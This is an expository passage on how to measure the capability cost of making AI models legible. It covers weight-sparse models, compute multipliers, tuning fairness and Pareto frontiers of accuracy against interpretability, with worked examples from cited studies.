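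The researchers chose two models that were equally good at prediction, so the experiment could not have found a loss of capability. An advocate could still accurately describe the result as a large gain in legibility with no loss of capability. A critic could use the same study to argue that legibility is extremely compute-intensive, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability.

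| What stays equal | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Dense model to sparse model | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
| Capability, roughly | Dense model to sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times more compute |
| Total parameters | More of them are zero | Smaller circuits, higher loss |
| Nonzero parameters | More zeros, so a larger total | Smaller circuits, lower loss |

Only the compute estimate addresses what a developer with a fixed computing budget gives up, and it does so indirectly. It is an estimate of how much more compute the developer would need, not of how much worse the sparse model would be without it.

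In the last row of the table, the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same. The wider model has more places to put its connections, so it can compute everything the narrower one could and more, and each unit has fewer connections to trace. Increasing total size therefore improved the Pareto frontier, the set of best available combinations of capability and legibility. But ordinary chips store and multiply the added zeros like any other number, so the wider model needs more memory and compute. Gao and colleagues have also found it hard so far to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

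Training on more text lowered the sparse models' loss but generally made their circuits larger, so the amount of data affects both capability and interpretability. Giving the two models being compared the same text may therefore favor one of them.

Even the size of a sparse model is uncertain, because it changes during training. *The Journey Matters* (2025) found that models pruned during training follow the same relation between size and loss as ordinary models if size is measured as the average number of parameters over training. Gao and colleagues usually reduced the share of nonzero weights from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training and then held it there, so the average is about 25%. By this measure, a model that finishes with one in a thousand of its weights nonzero would have an effective size about 250 times its final count. The relation may not hold for networks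 this sparse, but if it does, matching a dense model to the final count would ignore most of the capacity that the sparse model used while learning.

### How much of the penalty is engineering?

Part of the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty comes from hardware designed for dense networks. Modern AI chips move and multiply numbers in large blocks, and scattered zeros save no work if the chip processes the whole block. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A program that skips zeros must use the slower units. By those figures, it could be faster than dense multiplication once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found a benefit only below 1%.

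They think a better chip would reduce this problem but not remove it. A chip for sparse networks would need wiring that can bring any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic, so they consider it impossible for networks with scattered zeros to match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

Other causes look easier to fix. Many units in the sparse models permanently stop activating during training, which wastes the compute spent on them, and better ways of restarting them could help. The training method probably also searches inefficiently for the best set of connections to keep. Choosing the largest weights takes significant time, though a faster selection method reduced it. Gao and colleagues tried some faster programs but mostly left them out of training because they would have made the experiments harder to change.

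Sparse multiplication alone won't remove all the extra computation and memory used in training. To decide which weights to keep, the program calculates updates for all of them, including those it is about to set to zero. It also stores running averages for every weight, and attempts to discard most of these made training worse. Because the program removes connections gradually, an average of 25% of weights are nonzero during training, so even if it skipped every zero, it would do a quarter of the dense multiplication when running the model. Some experiments reached a similar final loss after removing connections much faster, so this extra computation may be avoidable.

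The estimate does not separate the compute wasted on zeros from the extra learning that sparse models need. Better software would reduce the waste without making the models less legible, so the estimate does not show how much extra compute legibility itself requires.

Other designs avoid training a capable sparse model from scratch. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. The dense model keeps its full capability, and people study the sparse one. This requires extra compute to train the sparse model, which may not match the dense one closely enough. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by limiting the sparse model to an important subject, such as deception.

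Barez and colleagues describe another approach, making a model's attention sparse. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and the training forces each part of the attention mechanism to use only a few. Performance stays close to that of the original model. One version requires the loss to match a dense counterpart's, so, as with the 16-fold comparison, the experiment's design partly ensures that capability doesn't fall. The constraint is also much weaker, because it makes clear which tokens the model uses but leaves the rest of the computation dense.

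### From a gap in loss to a compute multiplier

Researchers have long compared methods by the compute they need to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used this approach to track progress in AI, and argued that the approach needs only the learning curves that every experiment already produces. The compute multiplier applies the same approach to legibility. It is the compute the legible system needs to match the baseline's result, divided by the compute the baseline needs.

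If an experiment gives both systems the same compute and finds a gap in loss, a scaling law can convert the gap into a multiplier. A scaling law is an observed relation between a model's loss and the resources used to train it. Some loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. Call the rest R, the reducible loss, and suppose that it falls as a power of training compute C:

R = A × C^(−a),

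where A and a are constants. Suppose that at the same compute the legible system's reducible loss is higher by a fraction g. The baseline could have had that higher loss with less compute, C′. Dividing one equation by the other gives

(C / C′)^a = 1 + g, so C / C′ = (1 + g)^(1/a).

A small gap in loss can represent a large difference in compute. If a = 0.05, an illustrative value, a reducible loss 3% higher corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.03^20, or about 1.8. A 100-fold multiplier corresponds to a reducible loss 26% higher (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26), and a 1,000-fold multiplier to one 41% higher.

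Calculating the multiplier from total loss instead of reducible loss understates it. Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.0, half of it irreducible, and the legible system's loss is 2.06. The legible system's total loss is 3% higher, but its reducible loss is 6% higher, so the correct multiplier is 3.2, not the 1.8 that total loss gives.

The formula gives how many times less compute the baseline would need to match the legible system's loss. This ratio equals the compute multiplier only if both systems improve with compute at the same rate. Suppose the legible system improves more slowly, with an exponent of 0.045 compared with the baseline's 0.05. At a compute level where the legible system's loss is 26% higher, the baseline could match that loss with a hundredth of the compute, but the legible system would need about 170 times as much compute to match the baseline's loss. The multiplier would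 also roughly double with every thousandfold increase in the baseline's compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of language network, grows with scale. The penalty for weight sparsity could likewise be larger or smaller in models far bigger than those Gao and colleagues trained.

Matching two models on loss also covers only the first stage of a modern model's training. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Two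 models with equal loss may therefore differ in capability if one benefits more from the later stage.

Research on sparse autoencoders made early use of equivalent compute to study legibility. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a very large stock. Many of these features have patterns that people recognise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on the activity of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When they replaced the activity at one point in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's version, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

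By the measure that earlier studies used, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. That measure compares the rise in loss with the much larger rise that results from setting the activity to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with autoencoder) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose GPT-4's loss is 2.0, of which 0.5 is irreducible, and zeroing the activity raises it to 12. If the autoencoder raises the loss to 2.18, the share recovered is 9.82 out of 10, or 98.2%. But the reducible loss has risen 12%, from 1.5 to 1.68. With a = 0.05, that is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the compute. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder would have scored 91%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues objected to the older measure because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor autoencoder gets a high score.

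The 10% figure reflects the capability lost when the model is run through the autoencoder. A developer who uses the autoencoder only to inspect GPT-4 loses none of its capability, although building and running the autoencoder still takes compute. The figure also covers a replacement at only one point in the model, so it does not show how much capability a fully legible GPT-4 would lose.

In 2026, Barez and colleagues still included the older measure among their recommended tests. Researchers using it can replace the activity with zeros, its average or random noise. A more harmful replacement produces a higher score, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both used the same replacement.

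### From compute to years of delay

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a compute multiplier can also be expressed as a delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a system with multiplier M reaches that capability, on the same compute budget, after

delay = ln M / ln r years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that r is about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale and fitted the relation

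capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, they estimated that k is 0.168. For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. At this rate, a 100-fold penalty is a delay of 2.6 years and a 1,000-fold penalty a delay of 3.9 years.

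The rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different values of k, so estimates of r ranged from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after pretraining. It cites a standard earlier estimate of about 3, based on 2012 to 2023.

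| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay for a 100-fold penalty | Delay for a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If r is 1, the bottom of the range Ho and colleagues found, efficiency does not improve and the legible system never catches up.

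The conversion assumes that the yearly gain is constant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Greater spending on compute could explain some of that change, so the finding doesn't give a new value of r, but it makes a constant yearly gain less plausible. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the yearly gain is the same for small and large models, because they had too little data to test this.

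The compute budget also has to stay fixed, which is unrealistic for leading developers. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 100-fold penalty lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units, about three-quarters of the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Larger budgets and better algorithms together improved the best models by about 0.55 units a year. A developer whose budget grew as fast as everyone else's would therefore be about 1.4 years behind with a 100-fold penalty and 2.1 years behind with a 1,000-fold penalty. It would stay that far behind unless the penalty became smaller.

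Applying either set of delays to weight-sparse models also assumes that they benefit from new methods as much as dense models do. Improvements that depend on multiplying dense blocks faster would not help them as much. The penalty comes from small models trained only on Python, while the yearly gain comes from general-purpose models and a broad set of tests. The delay covers only training. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model that had caught up would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to run as a dense model of the same capability.

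## How much of a measured gap is unequal tuning?

Matching the compute for two training runs doesn't account for the earlier runs that developers used to choose their settings. Developers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training. They include the number of layers, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), and the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters). Developers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters, compare the results on data they have set aside (the validation set), and report the best one. The number of configurations they try is their tuning budget. A side with a larger tuning budget tends to report a better result, even if its method is no better.

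### The best of many trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this effect. Suppose a developer picks n configurations at random, and let V be the result of a single trial. The best result is no higher than some value v only if all n results are no higher than v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

expected best of n trials = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

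where the sum covers every possible result v, and the bracket is the probability that the best result is exactly v. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the calculation needs no extra training.

As an example, suppose that accuracy varies between trials along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Trials | Expected best, compared with the average trial |
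|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points higher |
| 10 | 1.5 points higher |
| 50 | 2.2 points higher |
| 250 | 2.8 points higher |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points higher |

If scores across tuning trials follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, two identical methods would differ by about 1 point when one had 50 trials and the other had 5. If legibility really lowered scores by 1 point, a study that gave the legible method 50 trials and the baseline 5 would find almost no gap. With the trial counts swapped, it would find a gap of about 2 points. The error is proportional to the standard deviation, so it would be about 3 points if the standard deviation were 3. Real scores often have a ceiling, and extra trials then stop helping sooner than they would on a bell curve.

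Some of the spread in results comes from the hyperparameters and some from chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Better hyperparameters give a better model, but a lucky run tends to do worse when someone repeats it.

Dodge and colleagues found that the tuning budget could reverse a comparison between logistic regression, which researchers often treat as an understandable model, and a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words. The task was to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, and each model had 50 random tuning trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy for larger ones. The best validation accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A researcher who stopped at five trials would probably have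 found logistic regression more accurate, even though it was 0.7 points less accurate after all 50.

### What happened when researchers retuned the baselines

By 2017, researchers had reported that several new language model designs outperformed the LSTM. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned the LSTM and two of its rivals with an automatic search, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives their results in perplexity on a standard collection of English text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

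| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automatic search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues credit careful specification of the model as well as tuning, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement. The highway network gained much less, probably because its creators had already tuned it more extensively, which Melis and colleagues call "nearly unavoidable during model development". When they retrained their best configurations from new random starting points, the average rerun was about one standard deviation worse than the selected run, so luck had contributed a little.

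*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven types of generative adversarial network, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Each type was tested with 100 random configurations on each of four sets of images. No type scored best on all four, and the one with the best score on celebrity faces had the worst on handwritten digits. The paper found no evidence that any newer type consistently outperformed the original, and concluded that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning. On the faces, however, the types' best scores still varied widely, from 30 to 66, with lower being better.

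A recent example concerns LoRA, an efficient way to adapt a language model by training small added matrices while its original weights stay fixed. Researchers have published many variants that they say work better. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier studies used a single fixed learning rate. They then tuned LoRA and nine variants separately, and all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another on mathematics problems with a small model. The next table compares LoRA with one variant, PiSSA, on mathematics with another small model.

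| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 4.6 points |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 points |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% | 0.2 points |

A researcher who used one learning rate for both methods could have found a large advantage for either. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and found gaps of no more than about 2 points between tuned methods.

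Weak tuning can also distort a compute multiplier. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers, the procedures that update a model's parameters, trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers, tuning each by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no further change helped. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. So if a legible model needed twice the compute of a well-tuned baseline, comparing it with the untuned recipe could show no gap.

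The benefit of tuning varies greatly between tasks. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned a neural network for predicting physical systems. Other researchers had been comparing their designs with published scores that the dataset's creators described as illustrative and barely tuned. Pincha and colleagues tried tens of configurations for each dataset and kept the original 12-hour limit on each training run. Their model had lower errors than both published baselines of its type on 15 of 17 tasks. The error was at least 75 times smaller on one task but hardly changed on several astrophysical tasks. Readers therefore can't correct for weak tuning by subtracting a standard amount from a published gap.

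None of these retuning studies imposed a legibility constraint. Researchers probably retune baselines mainly where they suspect a problem, so the typical error may be smaller. But the studies show that unequal tuning can create gaps as large as many reported capability losses from legibility.

### Who gets the extra effort in a legibility comparison

A legible method usually has a setting that the baseline lacks, the strength of its constraint, such as the number of rules allowed or the share of weights that must be zero. Each strength probably needs its own tuning, just as LoRA's variants need different learning rates. Suppose a team tries five strengths with 50 trials each and reports the best of all 250, while the baseline gets 50. In the bell-curve example, a constraint with no effect would then appear to raise the score by 0.6 points. If the team instead divides 50 trials among the five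 strengths, each gets only ten, and the same constraint would appear to lower the score by 0.7 points at any given strength.

Tuning the constraint's strength for accuracy alone can undo the constraint. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, point out that a fully tuned optimiser can't do worse than one it can imitate. This held in their experiments and contradicted rankings from earlier studies that had tuned fewer hyperparameters. Likewise, a method whose constraint can be set to zero can't do worse than the unconstrained baseline after enough trials. But the search may achieve this by choosing a strength so close to zero that the model is no easier to understand. Researchers should first decide how legible the model has to be, and then tune everything else.

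Researchers also tend to spend more effort tuning the method they are proposing. Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials were needed to match the published results of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simple word-overlap baseline needed 2 trials and the newly proposed model needed 20. If the new method is the legible one, this habit makes the capability lost to legibility look smaller than it is. The weak reproduced baseline in Kim and Lee's 2026 prover-verifier study raises the same concern.

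Shared tuning experience usually favours the unconstrained model. Someone who tunes a standard neural network starts from hyperparameter ranges that thousands of other people have already refined, and Choi and colleagues say this effort is hard to quantify. Fifty trials in a range known to work are more useful than fifty in a guessed range. The designer of a new kind of legible model often has to guess, so the measured gap may partly reflect inexperience with tuning such models.

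Hardware influences which settings a developer can try. Wen and colleagues found that an optimiser called Muon beat one called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues, in a concurrent comparison, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, and think the batch sizes differed because the two teams had different hardware. Legible designs that run slowly on ordinary chips, such as sparse networks without good software support, also get fewer trials in the same time. If each run takes ten times as long, the legible model gets only 5 trials in the time the baseline gets 50. In the bell-curve example, that adds about 1 point to the measured gap.

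Expert work is harder to count than training runs. Imagine a doctor and a statistician spend three weeks turning raw hospital records into a dozen meaningful inputs for a scoring system, then train it 20 times. They would probably report the 20 runs but not the three weeks. If the black-box model received only the raw records, the scoring system's results would include improvements that came from the experts' work rather than from the type of model. Giving both models the prepared inputs removes that advantage, but the black box may lose details it could have used.

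Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting experiments that includes the number of trials and the range of each hyperparameter, but not the hours of human work. The first two are simpler to report, yet of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges.

### Making the effort more equal

Giving both sides the same hyperparameters is not a fair test, because the best values can differ between methods. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fairness as giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well, but researchers disagree about what that requires.

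Equal trial counts are easy to check, and Lucic and colleagues used them, but the same number of trials covers a small search space much better than a large one. With five possible values for each hyperparameter, two hyperparameters give 25 combinations and six give 15,625. Lucic and colleagues still consider equal counts fair, because people who use a method with many hyperparameters face the same difficulty. That argument is good if the question is how well a method works for a typical user, but weak if the question is how accurate a legible model can be. Researchers can also change the number of hyperparameters they tune by leaving some at their defaults. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) notes that the optimiser Adam could count as several methods, from one that is easy to tune, with one tunable setting, to one that is hard to tune, with four.

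If every model gets equal compute for tuning, models that take less compute to train get more trials. In the sentiment experiment, one training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics chip. Equal time would allow 25 trials of logistic regression for each trial of the network. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%, still below the 39.8% that logistic regression reached within 50 trials, or 78 seconds. Matching time instead of trials would probably keep the simpler model ahead for longer.

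This remedy suits a developer with a fixed budget, but it can understate what a slow method could achieve, because time limits favour configurations that improve quickly. Within the 12-hour limit that Pincha and colleagues used, the selected models made between 4 and 596 passes through their training data, depending on the dataset. Seven of the 17 selected models were still improving when time ran out. In one case, extending the limit to 36 hours reduced the error by a further factor of 4.7.

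A third approach, recommended by Dodge and colleagues, is to publish a curve of the expected best result at every tuning budget. Comparing two methods' curves shows at what budget one overtakes the other and whether more tuning would still help. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019) add in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that the ranges a search draws from should count as part of the method, since well-chosen ranges make a method easier to use. This makes the ranges explicit but doesn't measure the experience that went into choosing them. The curves also assume independent random trials, so they don't describe a developer who adjusts each trial after seeing the last one.

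The original formula for these curves is also biased downwards, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Suppose five trials score 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88. The formula estimates the expected best of two trials as 85.6, because it allows the same trial to count twice. The unbiased estimate, which averages the better score over all ten pairs of different trials, is 86.0. In a simulation with 25 trials per model, the bias reversed the ranking of two networks at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Tang and colleagues also found that, at a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals calculated by a common method contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

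The fourth approach is to have each method's advocates tune it. AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, does this within fixed limits. In one track, entrants supply the ranges or configurations to try. In the other, the algorithm must choose its own settings, and the time this takes counts towards its score, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries beat the baseline in the first track, but only the winner was competitive in the second. A method can therefore do well with search ranges its advocates chose and still do poorly when tuning time counts. Neither track counts the work that entrants do beforehand.

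Having advocates tune the methods they favor can make a comparison fairer only if every method has an advocate. Pincha and colleagues published their code under the software project for the kind of network they retuned, which suggests they were well placed to tune it. Their model clearly beat the best of four published baselines on ten tasks. But two of those baselines were convolutional networks that nobody had retuned, and Pincha and colleagues warn against concluding that their design is better.

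Advocates may also choose hyperparameters using the test data, which exaggerates their results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this effect by training 36,000 models. The gains were usually small, and the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test data. But comparing such a model with one tuned on validation data was unfair. A competition can prevent this by keeping the test data secret.

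Studies that tuned the two models unequally can still be informative. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the model with less tuning wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. If the model with more tuning wins, the extra tuning could explain some or all of its lead. So when a legible model matches its baseline after less tuning, that is good evidence that it loses little capability on that task. The same result is much weaker evidence if the legible model had more tuning.

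## When is one number enough, and when may a study report zero cost?

Even a well-tuned comparison covers only one level of legibility. Requiring more legibility usually reduces capability further, so the full result is a curve of capability against legibility, called the Pareto frontier. A single number is enough when the use determines the level of legibility needed, for example when a doctor has 20 seconds to check each decision. Otherwise, an author can choose a point on the curve that suits the argument.

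### Building a frontier

To build a frontier, a researcher varies the strength of the constraint, such as the number of rules allowed, and trains several models at each setting. The researcher then discards every dominated system, meaning one for which another system is at least as good on both accuracy and legibility and better on at least one. Finally, the researcher measures the remaining systems on data not used in training or selection.

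The invented results below are for sets of rules that flag suspicious insurance claims. Legibility is measured by the time a trained reader needs to check one decision.

| Model | Accuracy | Checking time | Cost in accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90% | 600 seconds | – | No |
| 50 rules | 90% | 60 seconds | 0 points | Yes |
| 35 rules | 85% | 45 seconds | 5 points | No |
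| 25 rules | 86% | 40 seconds | 4 points | Yes |
| 12 rules | 84% | 20 seconds | 6 points | Yes |
| 5 rules | 78% | 10 seconds | 12 points | Yes |

One study can truthfully report that a model ten times quicker to check was just as accurate as the unconstrained one, and another that making decisions checkable in 10 seconds lowered accuracy by 12 points. Neither result gives the figure needed by an insurer whose staff have 20 seconds to check each claim. At that limit, accuracy falls by 6 points.

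A common shortcut is to combine both goals into one score, such as errors plus λ times the checking time, and find the best model for many values of λ. This can miss parts of the frontier. In the table, the 25-rule model beats the 50-rule model on this score only if λ is above 0.2 points per second, and beats the 12-rule model only if λ is below 0.1. No value of λ therefore selects it, even though it is the most accurate model that a reader can check in 40 seconds. A researcher who used the shortcut would report a loss of 6 points at that time limit instead of 4.

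Fresh data matter because discarding dominated models can make accuracy appear to rise as legibility falls, even when it doesn't. Suppose five models, ordered from most to least legible, all have a true accuracy of 85%, but by chance their measured accuracies are 84.2%, 85.9%, 84.8%, 86.3% and 85.1%. The 84.8% and 85.1% models are discarded because a more legible model scored higher. The other three rise from 84.2% to 86.3%, so legibility appears to lower accuracy by 2.1 points. On a new set of questions, all three should score about 85%.

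Testing on new questions corrects for luck in the choice of questions, but correcting for luck in training takes new training runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) calculates how many runs a comparison needs. If a random run of the better method beats a random run of the other 75% of the time, which is typical of published improvements, detecting the difference reliably takes 29 runs of each method. As that share falls below 60%, the number soon exceeds 500. Few researchers could do that many runs at every point on a frontier, so small bumps in a published curve are weak evidence of real differences.

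The slope of a frontier also means little if the legibility scores only rank the systems. Numbering the four frontier models 1 to 4, from slowest to quickest to check, gives costs of 4, 2 and 6 points for successive steps. Numbering them 0, 4, 6 and 12 keeps the same order but gives a constant cost of one point per unit. Claims that the cost per unit of legibility rises beyond some level therefore need a scale with meaningful distances, such as checking time in seconds. Ratings from 0 to 4, like those Emmons and colleagues use for chains of thought, probably don't qualify, since nothing ensures that moving from 0 to 1 helps a reader as much as moving from 3 to 4. A ranking is still enough to identify dominated systems and to give the cost at a named level.

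### The price of interpretability

Changing the definition of legibility can change which models are on the frontier. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) show this in *The Price of Interpretability*, with a measure based on how people explain models. People usually introduce a linear model one coefficient at a time and a decision tree one question at a time. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore treat a model as the end of a path of simple steps, and prefer paths on which the unfinished models already make sense.

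If c₁ is the model's error after one step, c₂ its error after two, and so on up to the final step K, the interpretability loss of the path is

loss = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷc_K.

A lower loss means a more interpretable path, and a model's loss is the loss of its best path. The parameter γ sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. When γ is very large, the number of steps matters most, so the measure resembles counting coefficients or questions. When γ is close to zero, the first steps matter most.

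Their example estimates a child's age from standardised height and weight. The best model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with an average squared error of 0.25. Explaining weight first would be confusing because the unfinished model would predict that heavier children are younger. Its error is 4.74, compared with 2.04 for a model that uses no information. If height is explained first, the unfinished model's error is 1.13. A "greedy" path, which makes each step as accurate as possible without looking ahead, starts with a much lower error but ends with a higher one.

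| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Loss if γ = 1 | Loss if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the best model, height first | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Greedy | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

With γ = 1, the greedy model is the more interpretable of the two final models but the less accurate. (A three-step path to the best model lowers its loss to about 1.28, which doesn't change this.) With γ = 10, the best model is both more interpretable and more accurate, so the greedy one drops off the frontier. The change happens at a γ of about 5. The data and the models' accuracy are the same in both cases, but the error added by choosing the more interpretable model falls from 0.14 units to zero.

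Bertsimas and colleagues also updated a model of average test scores in Californian schools. The original model used only the share of pupils who qualified for cheaper lunches, and its error was 0.122. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097, close to the 0.095 of the best linear model. The first step, adding the district's average income, did not reduce the error but prepared for later steps that did.

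The remaining gap of 0.002 comes from stopping after four steps instead of using the best linear model. It does not include any accuracy the school district would lose by using a linear model instead of a black box. Bertsimas and colleagues also did not test whether people found the step-by-step models easier to understand, so the choice of γ is a matter of judgement.

### What a computed frontier can guarantee

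An experiment can overstate the loss in capability if it misses a better legible system. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) rules this out for small problems. Its program builds flowcharts that imitate a black-box model. The program scores each flowchart on how often it agrees with the black box and on explainability, which is higher for flowcharts that have fewer questions and use questions the user prefers.

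The program turns the search into a logic problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. When the solver finds a flowchart on the frontier, the program can ignore any flowchart that is worse on both scores, and none can be better on both. It then searches only among flowcharts that agree more but are less explainable, or are more explainable but agree less. It repeats this until there is nowhere left to search. Torfah and colleagues prove that the result includes one flowchart for every pair of scores on the frontier.

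In one test, the black box decides when an aircraft on a runway can rely on its camera system. One flowchart matches its decisions on 94% of sampled cases and has an explainability score of 0.71. Another scores 0.89 with 90% agreement, and a third scores 0.95 with 61% agreement. A program that returns only one flowchart would not show that raising the score from 0.71 to 0.89 lowers agreement by only four percentage points.

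The proof applies to the chosen type of flowchart, the chosen scores and the sampled cases. Extending it to other cases requires a statistical argument. If there are N possible flowcharts, then to come within ε of the best possible agreement with probability 1 − δ, the program needs

ln(N/δ)/ε samples if some flowchart matches the black box perfectly, or 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² samples if none does.

Torfah and colleagues assumed a perfect match existed and used 333 samples for the runway, with ε and δ both at 0.05. Without that assumption, the same guarantee would take about 14,000 samples.

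Exact search also becomes too slow as the number of possible questions grows. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers a weaker guarantee. A fast search proposes decision trees, and for each tree a solver checks whether a better one exists within a small window around its scores. For the runway, the window was 2.3 percentage points of agreement and 5 units of explainability. A tree that passes this check could still be worse than one outside the window.

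They compared the two approaches on four main problems, with a 20-minute limit. The 2021 program computed the complete frontier for two of them, and the fast search alone found 8 of the 12 points on those frontiers. For the other two problems, the 2021 program found nothing, while the new method found at least four trees for each and verified two of them.

These guarantees are about scores, and the scores may not match what readers find easy. Joshi and colleagues calculate explainability as

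(B − m)(W + 1) + the sum of the weights of the questions used,

where B is the largest number of questions allowed, m is the number used and W is the highest weight. They intend this to put small trees first. For the runway, the user gives clouds a weight of 1, position 3 and time of day 4. If B is 5, a tree with one question about clouds and one about position scores 19, and a larger tree with one question about time and two about position scores 20. The solver would correctly rank the larger tree higher, whether or not readers agreed.

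### A selection rule can set the cost

Researchers often need to choose one point on a frontier, and their rule for choosing it can determine the cost they report. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that select a few pixels of an image and classify it from those alone, so that people can see what the decision is based on. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model that used the whole image. The table gives their results for recognising handwritten digits.

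| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when a separate model used the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
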